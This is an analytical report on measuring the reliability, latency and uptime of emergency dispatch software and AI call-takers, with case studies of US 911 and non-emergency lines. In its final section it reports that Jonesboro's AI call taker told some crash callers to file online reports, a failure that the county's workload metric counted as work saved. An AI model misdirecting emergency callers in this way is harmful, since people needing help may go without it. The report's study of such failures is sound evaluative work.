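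Moving to another city also changes the mix of calls. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another. A vendor's record in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence of how its system would perform in Glasgow.

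Finally, the test works only if someone notices the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report none. If the city's logs catch only half of all failures, 29,956 calls with no logged failure support a true failure rate of at most 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000.

### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

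A test provides evidence about the version tested. Suppose the system fails on its 20,000th call and the vendor fixes the fault. The 19,999 earlier successes came from the old version, and the new one has not yet handled a call. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

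Reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version of a system is, usually assuming that the fixes work. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. But total testing time rose from 22 times the estimated mean at the 40th failure to 70 times the estimated mean at the 130th. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

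Evidence from the old version is still useful after an update. If a tester replays 29,956 recorded calls through both versions and their outputs always agree, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the versions differ on fewer than 1 call in 10,000. If the old version had already passed its own test, the tester can add the two limits and say with at least 90% confidence that the new version fails on no more than 2 calls in 10,000. So even an update that changed none of the replayed outputs would reduce the supported claim from 99.99% to 99.98%, and the next update would weaken it further.

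If a vendor releases a new version every month, the 30-day test of each version would end just as the next one arrived. Testing the claim for cardiac arrests would require the city to run the same version for nearly 12 years, and no city would go that long without security patches.

### Can testing alone ever be enough?

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing can't demonstrate the most demanding reliability claims. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, the kind of requirement that applies to aircraft controls. That implies a mean time between failures of about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Reliability growth models didn't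 make testing feasible either. Extrapolating from six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long software will go on working. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failures for a time t₀, the chance of no failures in a further time t is

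t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This probability is one half when t equals t₀. After a month without a failure, the example city would have an even chance of a second such month and about an 8% chance (30/395) of getting through the next year without a failure. Without other evidence, an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires first observing a billion failure-free hours.

The difficulty applies only partly to dispatch. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour, and call anything above 1 in 1,000 per hour low reliability. At 99.99%, the example city's system would fail about once every ten days, or 0.004 times an hour. That is low reliability by their standard, and a month of calls can demonstrate it. Demonstrating 99.9999% would take more than eight years without a failure.

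They also concede that testing can work for systems that receive few inputs and can process them much faster than real time. Dispatch software may well qualify. At one second per call, a computer could replay 29,956 recorded calls in a little over eight hours. But different calls with known correct answers are in short supply. Butler and Finelli add that someone must check each output, which often takes longer than producing it. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each call, checking them all would take about 5,000 hours.

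Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for British nuclear power never let analysts assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, which is equivalent to a 99.99% success rate. This limit applied to risk calculations, and some software surely did better. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but that record came from operating very many copies, not from tests before installation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while recognising how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability that way.

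### Adding other evidence to the test

One reply is that a tester rarely starts with no opinion. Bayesian inference combines the tester's earlier beliefs about the failure rate, called a prior, with the test results. A vendor's record might inform the prior, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it adds less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 86% after five successes.

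Two testers who both claim to have no prior opinion about the failure rate can also get different estimates from the same results. If one treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing, the expected rate after 30,000 calls without a failure is 1 in 30,002. If the other uses the Jeffreys prior, another common "uninformative" choice, it is 1 in 60,002.

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by asking assessors for only the beliefs they can justify, and then searching every prior consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the least favourable answer. Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 call in 100,000, and has no view on how the other 10% is distributed. For a claim of 1 in 10,000, the worst case puts that 10% just above the claimed limit, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. Confidence in the claim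 after n clean calls is then

0.9 × (0.99999)ⁿ / [0.9 × (0.99999)ⁿ + 0.1 × (0.9999)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 calls, or a little over three years of cardiac arrests. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 32,700 calls, more than the 29,956 that the plain test requires, and one who starts at 10% needs about 57,100. The method saves testing only for someone who already has good reason to think that the system is ten times better than claimed. If the assessor's only belief is 90% confidence in the claim itself, the worst-case confidence stays at 90% no matter how many calls succeed.

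In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method to tests in which some cases fail. They calculate the lowest probability, given the assessor's beliefs, that the software will handle the next m demands without a failure. They caution that the results are conservative only for a particular claim, statistical model and set of observations, so a prior that is the worst case for one question may not be for another. Their calculation also assumes independence, and they note that small departures from it can have a significant effect. Salako and Zhao's version lets the assessor quantify doubt about independence.

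*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to the whole approach and argues that it is better to be candid than conservative. A deliberately pessimistic figure can lead to bad decisions when someone uses it in a later calculation. For example, if a city compares a pessimistic estimate for new software with a realistic one for its present dispatchers, it may reject the safer option. The objection is strong when a city must choose between two systems, but weaker when a vendor must show that one system meets a fixed standard.

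### Finding rare failures with fewer calls

Testers can also change which calls they use, most simply by collecting rare cases deliberately. A national archive could supply 30,000 recorded cardiac arrests without a 12-year wait. Testers would have to assume that the archived calls resemble the city's own and that whoever built the archive didn't leave out the confusing ones.

Importance sampling extends this to the overall rate. The tester deliberately includes a larger share of difficult calls than real traffic contains, then weights each failure by that kind of call's share of real traffic divided by its share of the test. Suppose storm calls are 1% of real calls and half of a 10,000-call test. Each storm failure then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 30 of the 5,000 storm calls fail and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.02/10,000, or 0.006%, which is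 below the 0.01% that the claim allows. But 5,000 ordinary calls without a failure can only put an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate for ordinary calls, which are 99% of real traffic. The method saves work only if the tester already has good evidence that ordinary calls are safe and knows how common the difficult ones are.

Simulation removes the shortage of calls, since software can generate a million callers overnight. But the results apply only to the simulated callers. If real people in a panic mumble, contradict themselves or pass the phone to a child, and the simulated ones don't, the simulated failure rate could be far too low. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about mathematical proofs of software, which apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world.

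Another option is to extrapolate from near-failures. If 1% of assignments take longer than 60 seconds, 0.1% take longer than 90, and each further tenfold drop in frequency adds 30 seconds, then 0.01% will take longer than 120 seconds. The tester can estimate this from a few thousand calls. This assumes that the worst cases are more extreme versions of the bad ones, which may be true of delays caused by a busy queue. It is much less plausible for a wrong address or a crash, because software failures, as Littlewood and Strigini put it, come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

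*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies this kind of extrapolation to language models. It estimates the probability that each query in a test set will produce a given unwanted behaviour. It then uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast how the highest of these probabilities will grow as the number of queries increases. The forecast extends a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales. For example, a language model answering emergency calls might fail on 0.01% of attempts at the worst call in a sample of 100, and on 0.1% of attempts at the worst call in a sample of 1,000. If the line continued, the model would fail on 10% of attempts at the worst of 100,000 calls, which is 100 days' worth in the example city.

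Forecasting is attractive because a developer can't test billions of queries before releasing a model but can extrapolate to that number from a smaller test. The forecast assumes that past queries are representative of future ones and that the test set is large enough to show the shape of the tail. The paper suggests that forecasters could test the second assumption and add estimates of uncertainty. It also discusses searching for inputs that make the model fail. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible and give the vendor something to fix, but it doesn't show how often real callers would trigger that failure.

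### Relying on a backup

Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. If dispatchers caught 99 of every 100 software failures, the software could fail on 1 call in 100 and the whole centre would still succeed on 99.99% of calls. A run of 299 calls without a failure would be enough to support that weaker claim about the software.

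The catch rate needs evidence too, because whatever causes the software to fail may well mislead the dispatcher. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. To show directly that dispatchers catch at least 99% of the software's failures, the city would have to observe 299 failures and find that dispatchers caught every one. At one failure in 100 calls, that takes about 29,900 calls, almost exactly as many as testing the 99.99% claim directly. The city could finish sooner by planting errors for dispatchers to find, but it would have to assume that they catch real errors just as often.

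## How response latency and uptime are measured

A unit assigned in 20 seconds and one assigned in 20 minutes count equally toward a success rate, so agencies and vendors also publish figures for speed and uptime. The worst weakness of those figures is that the slowest calls are often missing from the data.

### Where the clock starts and stops

A standard from NENA, the American association for 911 centres, defines call-processing metrics as measurements between events, so that numbers from different suppliers' systems can be compared.

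*Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (Roy Choudhury, Karmakar and Mitra, 2026) describes a system that lets people in a large crowd report a medical emergency through an app, by pressing a button or telling a chatbot. Software rates the severity and alerts medics on site and the ambulance centre. Across 202 reports from the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage in India, and a victory parade, the median time from submitting a report to a confirmed acknowledgement was 4.3 seconds. The paper compares this with 6.4 minutes for dispatch by radio at earlier pilgrimages, which would make the new system about 90 times as fast.

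Elsewhere, the paper gives 6.4 minutes as the average time before a medical response began on site, and reports that automated alerts cut this to 2.8 minutes. If that description is right, those two figures are the like-for-like comparison. The 4.3-second measurement ends much earlier, possibly when the ambulance centre's software has only confirmed that the alert was delivered.

Timing also seems to start late for people who used the chatbot. Their median time was 4.9 seconds, only 1.1 seconds longer than for people who pressed the button. But the chatbot asks for symptoms, location and contact details, and in a stress test it took a median of 1.4 seconds to reply at each turn. Hardly anyone could finish that conversation in 4.9 seconds, so most of it presumably happened before timing started.

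### Means, medians and percentiles

A few very long delays raise the mean but barely move the median. NFPA Journal (2023), the magazine of an American fire safety association, describes a study of how long 911 centres take to process calls. Centres that followed the association's standard processed 65% of calls in under 60 seconds, so their median must have been below 60 seconds, but their mean was 78 seconds. In centres that followed no standard, the mean was nearly 7 minutes. The standard may not explain the whole difference, since well-run centres are probably more likely to adopt one.

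Many agencies instead report the share of calls that meet a time limit. This is a percentile stated the other way round. If a centre answers 90% of calls within 15 seconds, its 90th percentile answer time is at most 15 seconds. Neither measure shows how long the other 10% of callers waited. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards* (2025), Atlanta's 911 centre answered 82.73% of its calls within 15 seconds and 84.88% within 20. Of the callers who waited more than 15 seconds, only about one in eight got an answer in the next five, and some may have waited for minutes.

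High percentiles describe the tail better but need a lot of data. Roy Choudhury and colleagues measured a 95th percentile of 8.1 seconds and a 99th of 12.4 seconds across 202 reports. Only about two of those reports were slower than the 99th percentile, so one more slow report could have changed it considerably. There is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰²) that a sample of 202 reports would all be faster than the true 99th percentile. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 reports. For the 99.99th percentile it takes 29,956, the same number as a test of a 99.99% success rate, because the calculation is the same.

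The paper's count of 202 medical reports may be too high. It includes 74 reports from the parade, which the paper elsewhere divides into 41 medical complaints and 33 reports of missing people. Without the missing-person reports, the total would be 169.

Evaluators have to time a whole process to get its percentiles, because the percentiles of its steps, unlike the means, can't simply be added. The same paper times the five steps the system's cameras take to raise a crowding alert. The means of the steps sum to 115 milliseconds, which is also the mean for the whole process. The 99th percentiles sum to 212 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile for the whole process is only 181, because the steps are rarely all slow at once. The medians sum to slightly less than the overall median.

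### Official targets

American targets for answering calls use percentiles. Under NENA's standard, quoted in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*, centres must answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and should answer 95% within 20. This time is measured from the call's arrival at the centre until the caller and call-taker can talk, so it excludes the time it takes to choose a unit or drive to the scene. Centres should check their results every month. NENA's *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available* says the association consulted APCO and the fire safety association to align their standards.

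States can make the targets binding. Utah does so in the Utah Communications Authority's *911 Minimum Standards and Best Practices* (2021), but it measures compliance over a calendar year. A centre with the same number of calls every month could answer 91% in time for eleven months and 80% in the twelfth, and still pass with an annual figure of 90.1%.

England sets targets for the ambulance's arrival and uses both averages and percentiles. Parallel Parliament's *Ambulance Services* reproduces a parliamentary answer with the targets and the results for January 2026:

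| Category | Average: target | Average: result | 90th percentile: target | 90th percentile: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 7 min | 8 min 8 s | 15 min | 14 min 27 s |
| C2 | 18 min | 35 min 4 s | 40 min | 1 h 13 min 53 s |
| C3 | – | – | 2 h | 5 h 2 min 9 s |
| C4 | – | – | 3 h | 6 h 37 min 43 s |

A service can meet a percentile target for response times while missing the target for the average. NHS England notes that ambulances have not met the C1 average since April 2021, but have met the C1 percentile in every month since December 2024. It would be accurate to report either result.

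The C2 target also has a looser version, an average of 30 minutes. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* dates it to January 2023, and NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, still described it as temporary when it published the results for February 2026. The C2 average that month was 28 minutes 57 seconds, which met the temporary target but missed the permanent one by almost 11 minutes. The rule for stopping the clock is stricter. If a C2, C3 or C4 patient needs transport, the clock runs until the vehicle that will carry them arrives, so a service can't stop it by sending a paramedic on a motorcycle.

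National averages also combine services with very different response times. AACE's *National Ambulance Data January 2026* (2026) puts the average C1 response time at 9 minutes 18 seconds in the three slowest ambulance trusts and 6 minutes 51 seconds in the three fastest. NHS England reports the mean time to answer 999 calls, which was shorter in April 2026 than in any month from 2021 to 2024, but a mean doesn't show how many callers waited for minutes.

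### Calls that drop out of the data

A caller who hangs up before anyone answers has no answering time. Under Utah's rules, centres must set their reporting software to "Exclude Abandoned" when they check their compliance. Suppose a centre has to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds. If it receives 1,000 calls and answers 850 in time, it scores 85% and fails. But if 60 of the other 150 callers hang up and are excluded, the centre has answered 850 of 940 calls in time, or 90.4%, and passes. Longer waits make more people hang up, so the exclusion raises a centre's score more when its waits are longer.

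There is a reasonable case for excluding some abandoned calls, because people sometimes dial 911 by accident and hang up within a second or two, before any centre could answer. A fairer rule would exclude only callers who hang up within 15 seconds and count everyone who gives up later as a miss.

According to the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026), the city's police received 2,948,076 emergency calls in 2024 and answered 2,400,789. The police don't explain what happened to the other 547,287 calls, or 18.6%. Many of those callers probably hung up while waiting, because on six sample days in August 2024 and August 2025 the centre answered only 44% to 65% of calls within 15 seconds. The police calculated that they needed 100 operators over 24 hours to answer 90% of calls that quickly, but on those days they assigned between 24 and 34, with some part-time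 help from colleagues.

In the crowd system, users abandoned about 7% of chatbot sessions, mostly while reporting missing people. The 4.3-second median cannot include people who gave up before submitting a report.

Agencies sometimes exclude slow calls deliberately, as CONFIRE (2021), a fire and ambulance dispatch agency in California, did in a draft evaluation dated 17 August 2021. That June it had begun sending some calls, such as those about chest pain, to dispatch before asking the full set of questions, and it had expanded its use of software that alerts the first unit automatically. The time between a call entering the dispatch queue and the first unit being assigned fell from 24 seconds to 9 for the most urgent calls, and from 28 seconds to 10 for the next most urgent.

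These results exclude every call that took more than five minutes from pick-up to the first unit's assignment. CONFIRE's staff review those calls separately, and the draft attributes the delays mainly to "atypical factors" such as language barriers, callers who disconnect and the lack of a valid location, not to dispatchers or the system. The draft doesn't state how many calls were excluded.

CONFIRE disclosed the exclusion and applied it to the periods before and after the change. That may be good enough for a manager who wants to know whether the new procedure speeds up an ordinary call. But callers who speak little English or can't give an address still need ambulances, and an automated system is more likely to struggle with them than with most callers.

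The exclusion can also hide the fact that a system is getting worse. Suppose 95 of every 100 calls take 2 minutes 30 seconds and five take 10 minutes. The true mean is about 2 minutes 53 seconds, but the reported mean is 2 minutes 30 seconds. If new software doubles the number of 10-minute calls, the true mean rises to 3 minutes 15 seconds and the reported mean stays the same. A delay that pushes a call from 4 minutes 50 seconds to 5 minutes 10 seconds would even improve the reported mean, because the call would no longer be counted.

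CONFIRE's draft compares ten weeks of one summer with the preceding 12 months, and CONFIRE warns that there is too little data to be conclusive. The draft doesn't specify whether its times are means or medians. In the table on automatic alerts, the listed changes for three of the eight groups of calls don't match the times beside them, though they do for the two most urgent groups.

### Load tests that wait for the system

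A load test sends simulated calls to a system to find out how well it handles them. Many test programs wait for the answer to each request before sending the next. If the system freezes, such a program stops sending requests. It then records one slow result instead of the many that real callers would have experienced, a problem engineers call coordinated omission.

Suppose a tester plans to send a dispatch system one simulated call a second for 1,000 seconds. The system normally takes half a second per call, but it freezes once for 100 seconds. A test program that waits for each answer before sending the next call records about 900 response times of half a second and one of 100 seconds. The 99th percentile is half a second and the mean is 0.6 seconds. A program that keeps to the schedule sends another 99 calls during the freeze, which wait 99 seconds, 98 seconds and so on. Even if the system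 clears this backlog the moment it recovers, the 99th percentile is 90 seconds and the mean is 5.5 seconds.

Tene (2013), in *Coordinated Omission*, the online post that set out the problem, found a real case in a test of logging software. The test program normally sent a message about once a millisecond, but ten messages took 536 milliseconds each, and each of these held up about 535 others that the program never sent. Adding the 5,350 missing results to the 5 million recorded ones puts the 99.95th percentile at 268 milliseconds or more. The same reasoning puts the 99.99th at about 480, tens of thousands of times the figure in the original results. (Tene's post gives 582, apparently a slip, since none of the missing delays could have been that long.)

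Correcting the results afterwards is difficult. Some programs time each request from the moment when they should have sent it. Friedrich, Wingerath and Ritter (2017), in *Coordinated Omission in NoSQL Database Benchmarking*, tried this on a simulated database that froze for one second. The corrected delays were longer than those from a program that had kept to its schedule, probably because the program that fell behind saved up its late requests and then sent them in a burst. Martin Thompson, an engineer who replied to Tene, worried that corrections could instead understate the delays. Filling in the missing results assumes that the missing requests would have done no harm, but they would have added to the load and might have brought the system down. A test that never stops sending requests is safer.

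A test that waits for each response before sending the next request is appropriate when the real users wait too, as a dispatcher at one terminal must do between searches. Emergency callers act independently and keep calling while the system is stalled. Brooker (2023) adds that the resulting queue takes time to clear, and a second stall may come before it has. A test that waits can therefore seriously underestimate the longest delays these callers would face.

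### Delays across several services

Delays add up along the dispatch chain much as failures do. If each of five services is slow on 1% of requests, independently of the others, the share of requests that meet at least one delay is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049

or 4.9%. Each service can report that 99% of its requests are fast, but only about 95% of callers get a fast response from all five. This is tail amplification, and it gets worse as designers add services. With 20 services, 18% of requests would meet a delay. To keep the figure at 1% for a chain of five, each service could be slow on only 0.2% of requests.

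If the services tend to slow down together, perhaps because they share an overloaded network, fewer requests are delayed, but some have five delays at once. One remedy is to also send a late request to a second server and use whichever answer comes first. This is fine for looking up an address, but repeating an alert this way might send two ambulances. A second request also doesn't help when the same cause is slowing both servers.

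### What counts as uptime

An availability of 99.99% allows 52.6 minutes of downtime a year, compared with 8.8 hours at 99.9% and just over 5 minutes at 99.999%. The percentage is the same whether the downtime is a single outage or about 3,150 interruptions of one second each, most of which callers would never notice.

A figure based on one outage is also very uncertain. If a system has one outage in a year, the exact 95% confidence interval for its long-run rate runs from about one outage every 40 years to between five and six outages a year.

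Availability by requests depends on when the outage happens. If the example city's system is down for 52.6 minutes on a quiet night, when calls arrive at 10 an hour, it misses about nine calls, and its availability by requests is 99.998% for the year. If the outage comes during a storm, with 300 calls an hour, the system misses 263 calls, and its availability by requests is 99.93% for the year. Availability by time is 99.99% in both cases.

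Availability measured by requests better reflects what callers experience, but a crashed server may not log the calls it misses. If the city relies on that server's own records, this figure could be 100% even in a year with a long outage. The city needs an independent count of calls, such as one from the telephone network.

Contracts may also exclude scheduled maintenance from downtime. Suppose a vendor takes the system down for four hours a month to update it and has another 52 minutes of unplanned downtime in the year. The system is down for almost 49 hours in total, so its availability is 99.44%, but it is 99.99% if the maintenance doesn't count.

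The exclusion is defensible when something else handles the calls. NENA's *Next Generation 9-1-1 Guide for 9-1-1 Authorities* (2020) describes routing rules that divert calls to a backup centre during planned downtime, such as a small centre's closing hours, and unplanned outages, such as an evacuation. If the diversion works, callers may hardly be affected. The city should then measure the availability of the whole service, including the diversion, not just the software.

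A system can also be partly down. The Los Angeles police describe their dispatch consoles as outdated and prone to failure, with no replacement parts available. When one fails, the operator has to move to another desk, which delays the response. If three of 30 consoles are broken, a vendor could call the system 100% available because it is still taking calls, while an operator might call it 90% available. A program that checks every minute whether a server responds could show the server as working even when the server can't find any address in one district.

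One way to measure uptime is to count a request as served only if the system completes it correctly within a stated time. Under this rule, a system that takes ten minutes to choose an ambulance counts as unavailable for that call.

### How much a backup adds

Backups can make a system available 99.99% of the time even if its parts are much less reliable. If two servers each work 99% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, so at least one is working 99.99% of the time.

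Common-cause failures, which disable both servers at once, reduce that figure. If they account for 5% of each server's failures and 5% of its downtime, the share of time when both are down is

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059

If 5% of each unit's failures have a common cause that also disables its backup, the system's availability falls from 99.99% to 99.94%, and annual downtime rises from 52.6 minutes to about 310 minutes. Common causes account for about 85% of that downtime. The 5% is an assumption, and a vendor would need records of past failures to justify any particular value.

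A third server of the same kind would raise availability only to 99.95%, not the 99.9999% calculated by assuming that servers fail independently. To reach 99.99% with three such servers, the vendor would have to reduce common causes to less than about 1% of each server's failures. Separate power supplies and network links would probably help callers more than another server.

The calculation also assumes that the backup takes over instantly. If a server with 99% availability fails 30 times a year and the backup needs two minutes to take over each time, the handovers alone cause 60 minutes of downtime, which is more than 99.99% availability allows.

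## Performance figures published by agencies and vendors

American emergency centres and their suppliers have published success rates for AI that mostly range from 94% to 100%, and hardly any come with a definition of success. Other published figures give the share of calls that software handled without a dispatcher, which measures workload saved. A safety measure would count the callers who needed urgent help and didn't get it in time. Among the call centres discussed here, only New Orleans has published anything close to such a measure.

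Readers can assess every claim by asking what the agency counted, out of how many calls, who checked, and what happened to the callers whose calls went wrong.

### New Orleans: "100 percent were processed properly"

New Orleans began using AI on live 911 calls in the autumn of 2023. Karl Fasold, who runs the city's 911 agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), says in Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) that it was the first American centre to do so. The tool, made by the software company Carbyne, handles only repeat reports of car crashes. Fasold told WWL, a local broadcaster, that each crash brings in 20 or more calls.

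OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) explains that the tool takes a call only when every operator is busy and the caller is within 200 metres of a crash that 911 already knows about. The tool asks whether the call is about that crash, and returns the caller to the queue for a person if they answer anything but yes. If they say yes, the tool tells them that 911 knows about the crash and that they may hang up unless they were involved or have something to add. According to Fox News, the tool can't dispatch anyone, set a call's priority or end a call.

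OPCD's spokesman, Jay Vise, said that staff had audited every call the tool handled in its trial phase and that "100 percent were processed properly". The agency didn't specify how it judged this, according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. Fox News adds that the audit covered all calls from the first three months and that OPCD says it found no false positives or false negatives. These terms presumably refer to calls the tool took when it shouldn't have and calls it should have taken but didn't.

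The agency checked its own system, and neither account gives the number of calls. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* provides a rough figure of more than 3,500 "events" in 90 days. If the audit covered 3,500 calls and found no errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1 in 1,170. That would support a success rate of at least 99.91%, which is good but not 100%.

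The audit could also have missed some errors. Suppose a driver sees a second crash 150 metres from the first, assumes the tool is asking about the one in front of her, says yes and hangs up. The recording would sound normal. An auditor would discover the mistake only by matching her call to later reports from the same street, and neither account mentions doing this. The harm would probably be limited for a crash that attracts 20 callers, because 911 would have many other chances to hear about it, but a cyclist lying in a side street might have only one caller.

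OPCD and Carbyne also differ on how much work the tool saves. OPCD says it handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a crash, but Carbyne expects it to handle six. OPCD's figure may describe rush-hour surges, since the tool takes calls only when every operator is busy and could hardly take 15 out of 20 on a quiet afternoon. Carbyne's 3,500 events come to about 39 a day, in a city with more than 1,000 emergency calls a day. Carbyne also says distressed callers got an answer "up to 40 seconds quicker on average", but it doesn't give the times before and after.

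Shreveport Times' *New Orleans using AI to answer 911 calls instead of human dispatchers* (2026) gave readers the false impression that software had taken over the city's emergency line. The *New York Post*, Fox and *Newsweek* ran similar stories, and worried residents called the mayor's office and council members. OPCD noticed the article on 7 August 2026 and published a correction. The newspaper revised its story on 10 August. The new version, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), describes the 200-metre rule and how other callers return to the human queue.

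Vise's "100 percent" is modest and believable for three months of repeat crash reports, though it would be astonishing for all 911 calls. Fasold treats the narrow scope as the main safeguard. He told Axios that he would happily use AI on the city's 311 information line, where a mistake is an inconvenience, but that on 911 "someone could die". OPCD is testing the software on other clusters of calls, away from the live system, and says it won't extend its use until it can ensure that the software works.

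### Idaho Falls and Volusia County: success rates without definitions

Several centres have given AI a wider role on their non-emergency lines. Aurelian, a Seattle company, supplies a voice assistant that asks callers what they need, answers routine questions, takes reports and transfers urgent calls to a dispatcher. Idaho Falls calls it AI Annie. KIFI's *Idaho Falls/Bonneville County ECC launches AI to answer non-emergency calls* reproduces a police news release, issued in the weeks after a September launch, that gives Annie "a success rate of 94%" without defining success. East Idaho News' *Bonneville County and Idaho Falls announce 'AI Annie'* repeats the figure from the same release, so it adds no independent support.

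The release also states that Annie handled 62% of calls alone and transferred 38% to staff. If the 94% refers to all calls, it must count most of the transfers as successes. That is reasonable, since Annie should pass urgent calls to a person. But the figure doesn't show how many of the failures were transferred calls and how many were calls Annie handled alone. Of every 1,000 calls, Annie handled 620 alone and 60 were unsuccessful. If all 60 were among the 620, nearly one in ten callers who dealt only with software had an unsuccessful call, whereas if all 60 were transfers, every one of those callers eventually reached a person.

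Idaho Falls could settle this with information it already has. Staff check every call Annie handles before dispatching anyone, according to the release, and each call has a recording and a transcript. A tally of the mistakes staff correct, sorted by the urgency of the call, would be much more useful than the 94% figure. The checking is a safeguard, but it also means that a call "handled entirely" by Annie can still take some of a dispatcher's time.

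Officials in Volusia County, Florida, gave a higher figure for the same company's product, which the county calls Ava. They said it was "successfully resolving 98.5% of non-emergency reports", according to FOX 35's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*, a story based on information from Aurelian and the sheriff's office. *VSO deploying A.I. assistant for non-emergency calls* (2025), the sheriff's office's launch announcement, describes an assistant that collects basic details and sends them to a dispatcher for review. "Resolving" may therefore mean only that Ava finished taking the report.

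The denominator is just as uncertain. FOX 35 attributes more than 70,000 calls since August to the county's dispatchers. News 6's *‘Isn’t here to take your job’* (2025), published on 11 November, gives more than 72,500 as the total for the whole centre. But the county took about 1,880 calls a day in 2024, including emergencies, so it should have received around 190,000 in that time. The 70,000 or so are more likely the calls that Ava answered. If Ava failed to resolve 1.5% of those, about 1,050 calls went unresolved, and nobody has published what they were about or what happened to the callers.

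Sheriff Mike Chitwood acknowledged in WFTV's *AI used at Volusia County's 911 call center* that Ava has trouble with some of the county's street names, which staff then have to correct. A wrong street matters much more when the call is about a crash than when it is about a barking dog. Asked what happens when the system mistakes an emergency for something minor, he pointed to the one supervisor who monitors its calls in real time.

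That supervisor may have several calls to watch at once. A reporter's test call to the same product in Snohomish County, Washington, took about three minutes, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. At that length, 1,000 calls a day amount to 50 hours of conversation, or an average of about two calls in progress at any moment, day or night. One person can probably follow two transcripts, but at busy times there may be six or seven, when the supervisor also has other work to do.

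Chitwood also described a successful transfer. A caller reported a crash with no injuries, a passenger then mentioned chest pains, and Ava transferred the call to a 911 dispatcher. This example shows that the transfer can work, but not how often Ava misses such a remark, because a call with a missed remark would look like an ordinary crash report until someone listened to it.

The county's best evidence of a benefit is how quickly staff answer 911 calls. During the testing phase, they answered an average of 93% within 10 seconds, and the sheriff later put the range at 96% to 100%. Both figures exceed NENA's target of 90% within 15 seconds. But neither was published with a figure for the months before the county began using Ava, so they can't show how much of this performance is due to the software.

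### Craighead County: when a mistake counts as work saved

Craighead County, Arkansas, has reported both a large drop in dispatchers' non-emergency calls and a dangerous kind of error. Police in Jonesboro, the county's largest city, announced their AI call taker, Lezle, in September 2026. KASU's *Jonesboro Police Introduce AI Call Taker For Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Lezle can recognise words such as "fire" and transfer the caller to a 911 dispatcher. After nearly two months, Lezle had cut dispatchers' non-emergency calls by 56% over the previous 30 days. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* attributes that figure to the local station K8 News.

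Lezle had taken close to 5,000 calls and handled more than half without a dispatcher. Terra Summers, a dispatcher there, said this had saved 70 hours of work. If Lezle handled 56% of 5,000 calls, or 2,800, the saving is a minute and a half per call, which is plausible for questions about records and warrants.

Summers also said that "in the very, very beginning" Lezle told some callers reporting a car crash to file an accident report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash. Staff report such errors to administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmers. Taylor doesn't report how many crash callers received the wrong instruction or whether any of them were hurt.

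A caller who is told to use the online form and hangs up has used no dispatcher time, so the call counts toward the workload saved. Suppose that Lezle handled 2,800 of 5,000 calls, or 56%, and that 28 of those were crash reports it wrongly sent to the online form. A safer system would have passed those 28 to a dispatcher and handled 2,772 calls, or 55.4%, which is a slightly lower score. A manager who looked only at the share of calls handled would see no problem with the first system and might even prefer it.

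Lezle's list of trigger words has a related gap. According to Summers, "emergency", "breathing" and "fire" send a caller straight to a person. A caller who says her father has collapsed and gone grey uses none of them. Lezle also asks questions to assess the situation, as Jonesboro Right Now reports, so it may well transfer her anyway, but a safety test would have to check whether it does.

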